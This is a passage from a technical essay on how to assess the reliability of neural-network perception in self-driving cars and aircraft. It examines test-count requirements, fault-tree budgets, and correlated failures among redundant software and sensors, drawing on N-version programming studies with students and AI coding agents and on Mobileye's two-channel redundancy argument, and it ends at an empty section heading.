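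A miss rate per image is still a sensible target while developers train a network and compare versions, because they can measure it quickly. But the evidence for the fault tree has to come from whole approaches to an object.

### Testing whole approaches

Ladkin and Littlewood show that if a program returns to the same starting state after each cycle, the whole sequence of inputs during a cycle can count as a single input. For the aircraft, each approach to a sign then becomes one trial that either succeeds or fails, so dependence among the 12 images no longer matters.

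If no failures occur, supporting a failure probability below p takes about 3/p trials for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. A limit of 2 in 10,000 therefore takes 15,000 or 23,000 approaches, respectively. At two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches take 7,500 flights. Testing on single images may be no easier, because Pai's 26,393 images also have to be independent. Developers would need to take them from separate approaches, since twelve pictures of one sign are not independent samples.

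The test is strict because it allows no failures. A system that fails in 5 of every 100,000 approaches, a quarter of the allowed rate, would still have a 53% chance of failing at least once in 15,000 approaches. Developers who want to allow a few failures need to test more approaches.

The approaches also have to be independent of each other, and 15,000 approaches to the same 20 signs would not be. In the extreme case of Salako and Zhao's model, every trial has the same result as the one before, so a system that fails 1% of the time has a 99% chance of passing the whole test, however many trials it includes. If the trials were independent, its chance of passing 15,000 of them would be practically zero. An assessor can state how strongly they doubt independence, and Salako and Zhao's method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with that doubt. In their nuclear example, they find that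 assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

Ladkin and Littlewood add that the inputs in service must follow exactly the same distribution as those in the test. They mention software whose developer had assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Similarly, the sign detector's test flights might all have taken place in daylight, or at airports with new signs that may fade after the test.

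Direct testing is feasible here because the alert is only an additional safeguard and its budget is large. The NRC draft estimates that a reactor protection system, which should fail no more than about once in 100,000 demands, would need hundreds of thousands of tests without a failure. The motorway perception system that Oboril and colleagues considered is allowed one serious miss every 20,000 hours, so the same rule gives 60,000 hours of driving without one.

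### Failure rates assigned from a total

Pai's calculation produces figures that a test can contradict. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) also start from a budget, but they only divide it among possible failures. Their fault tree has a collision as its top event and 29 basic events, from a failed camera to a cyberattack. They limit the total failure rate to 100 FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. This is a target for random hardware failures at level B of the car industry's safety integrity scale, and they apply it "notionally" to software as well. They then assign failure rates to the basic events at random, keeping the total within the limit.

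The event "failure to detect existing objects" receives 6.46 FIT in this way, and the perception system as a whole receives 46.06. (One passage gives 40.06, apparently a slip.) Dai and Kantarci conclude that perception contributes most to the risk of a collision, but this result follows largely from how they drew the tree. Eighteen of the basic events can each cause a collision alone, and their rates add up to exactly 100 FIT. Eight of these are perception events, so dividing the total equally among the eighteen would have given perception 44 FIT. If Dai and Kantarci had split missed objects into missed pedestrians, missed cyclists and missed cars, an equal division would have given perception 50 FIT for the same car.

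They also convert the tree into a Bayesian network. Such a network could represent dependence between the events, but theirs copies the tree's AND and OR gates and gives the same collision probability as before, 0.001 in 10,000 hours. The margins they report, such as ±0.917 FIT for missed objects, measure how much the rates varied between repetitions of the procedure, not how often a real network misses objects.

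Dai and Kantarci reasonably offer the rates as targets for designers, but a target of 6.46 FIT is hard to interpret for a neural network. It corresponds to one failure in 155 million hours, and supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 464 million hours without a failure. It also isn't clear what should count as a failure. In their tree, a missed object is enough to cause a collision, so the event has to be what Czarnecki and Kuwajima call a hazardous error pattern rather than a miss in one frame.

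A rate per hour suits a camera that may break down at any time. A network fails when it meets particular scenes, so its rate depends on how often they occur:

failures per hour = encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter

A car that has to react to an obstacle ten times an hour could fail once in 1.5 billion encounters and stay within 6.46 FIT. In a city where it has to react 100 times an hour, it could fail only once in 15 billion encounters under the same limit, so the network has to fail a tenth as often per encounter.

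Measured rates could be far higher than the assigned ones. The academic lidar detector that Oboril and colleagues tested had three serious misses in 1.4 hours, or about two billion FIT. Not every such miss would cause a collision, and a commercial system should do far better. But even if dangerous misses were a million times rarer, entering their rate in Dai and Kantarci's tree would attribute about 96% of the calculated risk to missed objects.

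## Why separately built components fail on the same inputs

When one detector isn't reliable enough, a designer can add a second and have the car brake if either reports a pedestrian. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and they fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But components built by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, even when the teams never communicate. The theory and many of the best experiments come from conventional software, because researchers can ask many people, or now many AI systems, to write the same program.

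### The beta factor

Two pumps can fail together because of a flood, a bad batch of seals or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. Reliability engineers often allow for such common-cause failures with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. If each component fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared causes, and the squared term covers independent failures that happen to coincide. For p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is about 1 in 10,000. This is 100 times what it would be if all failures were independent, even though only one in ten failures of each pump has a shared cause. In a fault tree, the analyst adds a basic event with probability βp and uses an OR gate to combine it with the AND gate for the two separate failures. The jammed shut-off at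 the gasoline tank was a shared cause, with a β of 0.5.

A second copy of a program has the same errors as the original and fails on the same inputs, so β is 1 and the copy gives no protection against those errors. Engineers therefore developed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from one specification and a voter picks the majority's output. They hoped that the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

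### Why difficulty makes failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately built programs can't be assumed to fail independently, even under ideal conditions. Their model considers all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. The model then draws two programs independently at random.

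On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Since nobody knows which input will come next, the probability that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure probability of a single program, so two programs would fail together with probability E[θ]² if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. No matter how strictly the teams were kept apart, two programs therefore fail together more often, on average, than independent ones would. This happens because one program's failure is evidence that the input is difficult, and the other program is more likely to fail on a difficult input.

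Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate this with a program that has only five possible inputs:

| Input | Probability of the input | Difficulty | Contribution to P(one program fails) | Contribution to P(both fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.00221 |
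| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

If the two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same input would be 0.0058 squared, or 0.000034. They actually fail together about 110 times as often as that. When one fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

The argument also applies to neural networks if the population is all the networks that teams might have trained. In the example of the two detectors that each missed 10% of pedestrians at dusk, the difficulty was 0.1 at dusk and 0 at other times.

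Adding more versions can reduce failures much less than independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input makes more than a tenth of all possible programs fail. Majority voting among five programs reduces the failure probability about 100-fold, whereas independence would predict a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. Voting can also increase the probability of failure on very difficult inputs. If 60% of all programs fail on an input, a single program fails with probability 0.6, a majority of three fails with probability 0.648, and a majority of a very large number fails almost certainly. Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they chose these distributions for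 illustration.

### When different methods find different inputs difficult

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are difficult for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If one team uses method A and the other uses method B, each method has its own difficulty function. Both programs fail on input x with probability θ_A(x) · θ_B(x), and averaging over the inputs gives

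P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for A also tend to be difficult for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the methods are identical, the covariance becomes the variance, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

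Suppose a camera network misses 10% of pedestrians in the dark and a lidar network misses 10% in heavy spray. Each condition occurs in 1% of encounters, and the two never occur together. Each network then misses one pedestrian in 1,000, but they never miss the same one. If another 0.1% of encounters involve both darkness and heavy spray, and each network independently misses 10% of pedestrians in them, both networks miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. That is about eight times the rate predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates, so the rare combination outweighs the benefit of using sensors that fail in different conditions.

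When failures are rare, covariance can raise the probability of a joint failure much more than it can lower it. If two components each fail with probability 0.001, their joint failure probability under independence is one in a million. Negative covariance can lower that at most to zero, while positive covariance can raise it to as much as one in 1,000. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system.

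Using different methods still helps on average. On every input, θ_A · θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B², so the probability that a mixed pair fails together is at most the average of the probabilities for a pair built with A and a pair built with B. But if B is much worse than A, two programs built with A may fail together less often than a mixed pair.

### The joint-failure formula

These models describe averages over programs that teams might have written. For two particular components, Littlewood and colleagues derive a formula of the same form, with the covariance of the components' actual failures. The error correlation ρ is this covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and it measures how far two components fail on the same inputs. If both fail with probability p, then

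P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p) ≈ ρp + p²

For p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.6, this gives 0.0006 + 0.000001, or about 6 in 10,000, compared with one in a million if the failures were independent. The second detector therefore reduces the number of undetected pedestrians by 40%, whereas independent failures would reduce it by a factor of 1,000.

By the same approximation, ρ is almost equal to β when p is small. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, ρ is Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p). Suppose one encounter in 600 is so difficult that 60% of all detectors would miss the pedestrian, and no detector fails in the others. A single detector then fails with probability 0.6/600 = 0.001, and two fail together with probability 0.36/600 = 0.0006, so ρ is again about 0.6.

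A low correlation can hide strong dependence when one component is much better than the other. If one fails with probability 0.001 and the other with probability 0.0001, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.32. At that maximum, the better component fails only when the other does, so adding the worse one achieves nothing. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single coefficient could describe a dependence that varies from input to input. Analysts who use the formula for vision networks therefore need to know the conditions under which ρ was measured.

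### Twenty-seven programmers

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

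The 27 programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 tests, just under 1% of the total. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas only about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those tests.

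Components that share a mistake don't always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Their programs each failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but only eight tests caused more than one of them to fail. An analyst therefore can't determine how often components will fail together just by counting the mistakes they share.

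A common background didn't explain the results either. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, and the programmer with the most real-time systems experience made several of the same mistakes as others. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. According to Littlewood and colleagues, later experiments gave similar results.

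### The same experiment with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used 69 combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and each combination produced one program from the original specification. Of these programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random tests.

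The AI-written programs were better individually, with 27 of the 48 never failing, compared with six of the students' 27. But two or more of the AI-written programs failed together on 429 tests, far more than the 115.36 expected if their failures were independent.

The ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence because a test with joint failures counts only once, even if 18 programs fail on it. The published totals are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on another 10. If the 13 Pascal programs had failed independently of each other, about 2.7 joint failures would be expected among them, but Ron and colleagues observed 419.

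Most of the joint failures come from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions require the program to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle often contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, although a circle of radius 1 contains them. An error that affects 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 acceptance tests.

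Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition seems clear enough, though, so a better specification might not have prevented this mistake. The models may also have learned the mistake from the same source, since their training data overlap and the specification has been public for 40 years.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. They do not say what independence would have given, but a rough estimate is easy to make. A single program fails with an average probability of 387.44/1,000,000, or 0.000387. A majority vote fails if at least two of the three programs fail, and there are three possible pairs, so

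expected failures ≈ 3 × 0.000387² × 1,000,000 ≈ 0.45

Independence would therefore have left fewer than one failure per million tests, where the actual groups had 131, about 290 times as many.

Even the reduction to 131 is due in large part to one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs failed about 173 times on average. In most groups, the other two members outvoted the bad program on the inputs where it failed alone.

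Ron and colleagues observed no failures in 11,844 of the groups, or 68%. In 10,296 of these, at least two members never failed, so the majority was always right. In the 7,000 groups where at least two members failed on some inputs, voting eliminated every failure in only 22% of cases.

Programs could fail on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or by different coding agents. In 146 pairs of programs in different languages, both programs had failures, so a correlation could be calculated. In 81 of these pairs, the correlation was exactly 1, meaning the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

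### Two further studies of AI-written code

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 competition programming problems to twelve language models, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed basic tests. For each pair of the remaining programs, they calculated how many failures the two would share if each program's failures fell on random tests. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than that, and the figure rose to 71.8% for edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

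Voting among three programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the shares were only 27% and 24%. Using different languages helped a little, and using different prompts hardly helped at all. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the best single model's 0.98.

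The value of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as the share of programs that pass every test, but by their counts only about 68% of the programs they kept did so. Their averaging over problems instead of programs might explain some of the difference. They also used mostly small or older models, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

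Nogueira and colleagues' calculation assumes that all tests are equally difficult, which they treat as a limitation. But in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, programs fail together because tests differ in difficulty. Correcting the calculation for these differences would help explain the joint failures but would not make them rarer.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had the same underlying fault: they used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and did not account for how the values were arranged on it.

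Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI-written programs with ones that people had submitted to a programming website before language models were common. For each of three small mathematical problems, they asked 14 models for a total of 24,800 programs. They then formed pairs that fail only if both programs fail, and divided the failure probability of a single program by that of a pair. The table gives this improvement factor for two of the problems, each at a chosen average failure probability p:

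| Pair | "3n+1" problem, p = 10⁻⁴ | "Factovisors" problem, p = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Two human-written programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI-written programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The joint-failure formula gives an improvement factor of about 1/(ρ + p), so the factor of 168 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.006. When failures are this rare, even such a small correlation can remove most of the benefit of a second program.

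The mixed pairs did well because people and models found different inputs difficult, as Littlewood and Miller's theory would suggest. In the 3n+1 problem, a program must find the longest number sequence that starts anywhere between i and j. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human-written programs failed, but only about 2.5% of those from commercial models did. The tests used values of i up to 100 and values of j up to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of the possible pairs. Many programmers had probably forgotten this case, since a program that counts upwards from i to j finds nothing if i is larger.

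Some of the mixed pairs did better than independence would predict, which means their failures were negatively correlated. One of the most extreme figures came from pairing human-written programs with those from smaller, openly available models, which gave a factor of 2.9 million at p = 10⁻⁵, where independence would give 100,000. Almeida and colleagues call this value deceptive. They obtained such low failure probabilities by discarding all but the best programs, so results at this level can depend on whether the few remaining faults happen to overlap.

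### What redundancy is still worth

The joint-failure formula also shows how much a second component can achieve at a given correlation:

| Error correlation | Improvement if p = 0.001 | Improvement if p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.01 | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

At a correlation of 0.1, a second detector could still provide a worthwhile tenfold improvement. However, a car that brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian also brakes for the false alarms of both. Making the detectors better hardly changes the improvement factor unless their correlation also falls.

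Redundancy also protects against an unusually bad component. Developers can't always tell in advance which version is bad. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, voting removed most of the failures of a program that was 27 times worse than average. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three were about ten times as reliable as single programs on average, according to Littlewood and colleagues. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average improvement is weak evidence about any particular system.

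Airbus put separately developed programs into the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340, but Littlewood and colleagues note that certification did not rely on the programs being different. Boeing decided against separate programs for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements.

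In a fault tree, correlation between the detectors' misses lowers the miss rate each detector is allowed. If the car may leave one pedestrian in a million undetected, two independent detectors can each miss one in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.6, each can miss only about one in 600,000. Adding the second detector then raises the allowed miss rate by only about two-thirds over the one in a million required of a single detector.

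The analyst could avoid assuming a correlation by testing both detectors together and counting the pedestrians that both miss. But showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent encounters without a joint miss, the same number needed to show that limit for a single detector. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

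## How strongly the errors of redundant perception systems are correlated

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, splits a car's perception into two channels, one using only cameras and the other using lidar and radar. According to Mobileye, the system's probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' probabilities of missing it. This holds only if the correlation between the channels' errors is practically zero, and the correlations that can be calculated for neural networks so far are much higher.

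### Mobileye's case for two channels

In Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each sensor channel has to build a complete model of the car's surroundings by itself, whereas many developers combine the data from all sensors into a single model. Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on lidar and radar alone.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives two reasons for using separate perception channels. The first is that a separate lidar-radar channel could keep the vehicle driving when mud covers a camera lens, whereas a system that relies on all its sensors together may not cope. This advantage doesn't require the channels to be strictly independent. The second is that separate channels would need much less testing, which does depend on their independence.

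Weast, who worked for Intel and Mobileye, estimates that a human driver causes an injury accident about once in 50,000 hours and sets a target of once in 10 million hours for an autonomous car. Showing this directly would take at least 10 million hours of driving, or 300 million miles at 30 mph. (Weast writes 30 billion, apparently by mistake.) But if each of two perception channels fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours. A fleet of 100 cars could test each channel to the 10,000-hour level in a few months.

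Counting by the hour makes this estimate cautious in one respect. If failures were independent and lasted only a second, two of them would overlap about once in 180 billion hours. But even a small correlation matters far more than the choice of time unit. With the joint-failure formula and Weast's figure of 10⁻⁴ per channel, the results are:

| Error correlation | Average time between joint failures |
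|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million hours |
| 0.001 | 9 million hours |
| 0.01 | 990,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 100,000 hours |
| 0.4 | 25,000 hours |

At a correlation of 0.001, the car already misses its target. At 0.4, it does worse than Weast's human driver.

Mobileye has also compared the channels to an iPhone and an Android phone in the same pocket, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment (reprinted in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*). The analogy works well for failures that begin inside each phone, but it doesn't cover failures with a shared external cause, such as both phones losing their signal in a tunnel.

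An earlier paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), makes the argument more carefully. It doesn't assume full independence, only that two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would. If the car follows the majority of three subsystems, and each has a probability of at most p of missing a danger and at most p of reporting one that isn't there, then

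P(the majority is wrong) ≤ 6cp²

To keep dangerous errors below one in a billion hours, each subsystem's hourly error probability p has to be around 10⁻⁵, which takes roughly 100,000 hours of testing per subsystem instead of a billion. That much testing is enough only if c, the factor by which correlation raises the probability of a joint failure above its value for independent errors, is small. By the joint-failure formula, c is about 1 + ρ/p, so at p = 10⁻⁵ a correlation ρ of only 0.01 makes c about 1,000.

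The paper does give physical reasons to expect a small c. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, which rarely affect a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that it would make a camera miss objects and a lidar report false ones. This argument is only partly convincing, because fog also weakens the lidar's signal, so a lidar can miss the same car as the camera (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*).

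In 2024, Mobileye described a refinement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake, it amounts to a majority vote among the camera, radar and lidar subsystems. For decisions with more than two options, such as where the lane runs, the guardian checks the primary system's proposal and switches to the fallback if it finds a problem. The vote avoids much of the unnecessary braking that would occur if any one subsystem could stop the car, but two subsystems that miss the same pedestrian outvote a third that detects the pedestrian. Even if the subsystems fail independently, this happens about three times as often as two specific subsystems both missing the pedestrian, because there are three possible pairs.

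In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) also say that a long average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient, and that a developer must eliminate unreasonable risks as well. Calculating that average time still requires a figure for how often two subsystems fail together.

### An early measurement on small images

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise either handwritten letters or the subjects of tiny colour photographs, and measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. The last two columns of the table follow from the measured accuracies and correlations.

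| Images | Training data | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Both networks wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Shared | 91% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | Separate | 90% | 0.57 to 0.58 | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | Shared | 72% | 0.73 to 0.74 | 23% | 8% |
| Photographs | Separate | 66% | 0.65 to 0.66 | 26% | 11% |

Giving one network an extra layer or drawing the initial weights differently hardly changed the correlation. Training the networks on separate data lowered it but also made them less accurate, so both were wrong at the same time about as often as before on letters, and more often on photographs.

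The loss of accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues say that every network trained on half of the data in both arrangements, and one network's accuracy shouldn't depend on which images another network has seen. If the networks with separate data actually had fewer images, separate data can achieve more than it did in this experiment.

The images were also sorted into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. When the networks were trained on separate data, the correlation between their errors was only 0.23 to 0.28 in the most uncertain group but at least 0.94 in the two most confident groups. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too, so a monitor that relies on their confidence would miss these joint errors. The confident groups probably contained few errors, though, and some may have been labeling mistakes,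 which count as errors for both networks.

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to make the networks' errors less correlated by penalising each network during training for assigning high probability to the other's wrong answers. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but lowered average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

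With five networks, the strongest penalty reduced the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.43, mainly by making some of the networks much less accurate. The share of letters that all five got wrong rose from 4% to 7%. A correlation coefficient is a poor training target because a network can reduce it by making extra errors that the others don't make.

To imitate different sensors, the researchers showed each of five networks the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation was only about 0.25, but all five networks were wrong on about 3% of the digits, roughly 30 times the rate expected from their individual accuracies if their errors were independent. Training against shared errors gave no further benefit. This result is weak evidence about real sensors, because five views of a digit are much more alike than a camera image and a radar signal.

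### Why a low correlation is hard to prove

Gottschalk and colleagues found that developers would save almost no testing by measuring the correlation once, showing that it is negligible, and then testing each channel separately.

Take again a limit of one joint miss in a million, which lets independent channels each miss one object in 1,000. Each channel then needs only about 3,000 trials without a miss. But the joint-failure formula adds ρ × 0.001 to the probability that both miss, so the correlation can't be much larger than 0.001. An estimate from n trials has a margin of error of about z/√n, where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence that the correlation isn't higher. To reduce the margin to 0.001, the developer needs

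n = 1.645² / 0.001² ≈ 2.7 million trials

Testing the whole system directly would take about 3 million.

The two numbers are close because such a small correlation affects only how often both channels miss the same object, so the developer has to wait for the same rare events either way. The formula is also somewhat optimistic, because the expected counts are small and hard to tell apart. In 2.7 million trials, two independent channels would miss the same object 2.7 times on average, and channels with a correlation of 0.001 would do so 5.4 times.

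Whether the errors are independent matters because independence would greatly reduce the testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues used data on fatal accidents in Germany to estimate how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that a perception system is safe enough. In their most favourable scenario, automated driving has to be ten times as safe as human driving, and perception is allowed to account for half of the remaining risk.

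| What the developer tests | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| The whole system | 1.5 trillion |
| Two subsystems with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion |
| Two independent subsystems | 52 million |
| Three independent subsystems | 1.5 million |

Labelling 1.5 trillion frames would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019, while a large company could afford to label 52 million. But a developer can use the last two rows only if they already know that the subsystems are independent, and none of the correlations in the table of trained pairs was close to 0.01.

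### Camera and lidar detectors on real roads

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same road scenes and recorded which of them found each object. Their main results cover 187,544 objects from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. They don't report the error correlation, but it follows from their counts. The camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector 39.8%. Independent detectors would both have missed 21.3%, but these two both missed 31.2%. The correlation is therefore

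ρ = (0.312 − 0.213) / √(0.536 × 0.464 × 0.398 × 0.602) ≈ 0.40

The same calculation gives different values at different distances:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
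| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

All of these values are below the 0.57 to 0.74 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured for networks with the same kind of input, so using sensors that rely on different physics probably lowers the correlation. For example, the camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because a cone reflects far fewer laser pulses than a truck. The correlation is about 0.31 for pedestrians and 0.51 for trucks.

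The comparison is rough because finding a truck on a road is a different task from reading a letter. A fairer test would compare the camera-lidar pair with two camera detectors on the same objects. The camera and lidar detectors also came with published weights, and if their developers trained them on the same labelled objects, separate labels might reduce the correlation further.

Some conditions cause errors in sensors that work on different principles. A parked van can hide a child from both the camera and the lidar because they are mounted on the same car. A child farther away appears smaller in the image and returns fewer lidar points. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance and apparent size affect camera detectors more than lidar detectors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes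 that using different sensor principles can often reduce such common influences but can't eliminate them.

If the close-range correlation of 0.16 also applied to dangerous failures, Weast's two channels would fail together about once in 62,000 hours, hardly better than a human driver. It may not apply, because these detectors miss many objects that a commercial system would find, and the table counts misses at single moments, most of which a tracker could bridge. The remaining failures of a much better system might be more strongly correlated if they occur in cases that are hard for every sensor, or less correlated if they come from quirks of one network.

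The definition of a miss also matters. A detection counts only if the reported outline, seen from above, overlaps enough with the true one. For a pedestrian 70 cm wide, a sideways error of about 40 cm is enough to turn a detection into a miss, even though the car would still brake.

Cao and colleagues tested no radar detectors and didn't examine weather, where radar should help most, so their results test only part of Mobileye's argument. The results do suggest that keeping channels separate lowers accuracy. A system that merged the two detectors' results at the end scored 66.7 on the standard accuracy measure, while four networks that combined camera and lidar data internally scored between 67.3 and 72.1. The networks differ in other ways too, but combining data early can turn two faint signals into a detection. In a fault tree, a network that combines data internally is one component, however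 many sensors feed it.

### Faults that reach several sensors

The sensors that supply the networks can also have faults. Possenti and colleagues sort these by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and "synergistic" faults, which are combinations of the others. They also published software that can add 94 kinds of fault to recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Earlier catalogues mostly treated one sensor at a time, which makes it easy to overlook a cause that affects two sensors.

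Software, calibration and combined faults are the main threats to independence across sensors. Calibration establishes where each sensor is and which way it points. If a sensor turns by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres from its true position. Vibration and heat can both cause calibration to drift, and Possenti and colleagues cite separate studies of temperature-related drift in lidar and in radar. Hot weather could therefore affect the camera and both sensors in Mobileye's second channel at the same time.

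Timing faults work in a similar way. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a clock that is off by a tenth of a second shifts the measured positions of stationary objects by 1.4 metres. If both channels use this clock, they will report the same wrong position, and a monitor that compares them will not detect the error.

An analyst can add the failure of a shared clock or calibration procedure to the fault tree as a separate basic event connected to both channels. If the clock fails dangerously once in a million hours on average, the two channels will fail together at least that often, even if each is otherwise perfect. Possenti and colleagues' list helps the analyst find these events but doesn't give their frequencies.

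### When a false assumption of independence does harm

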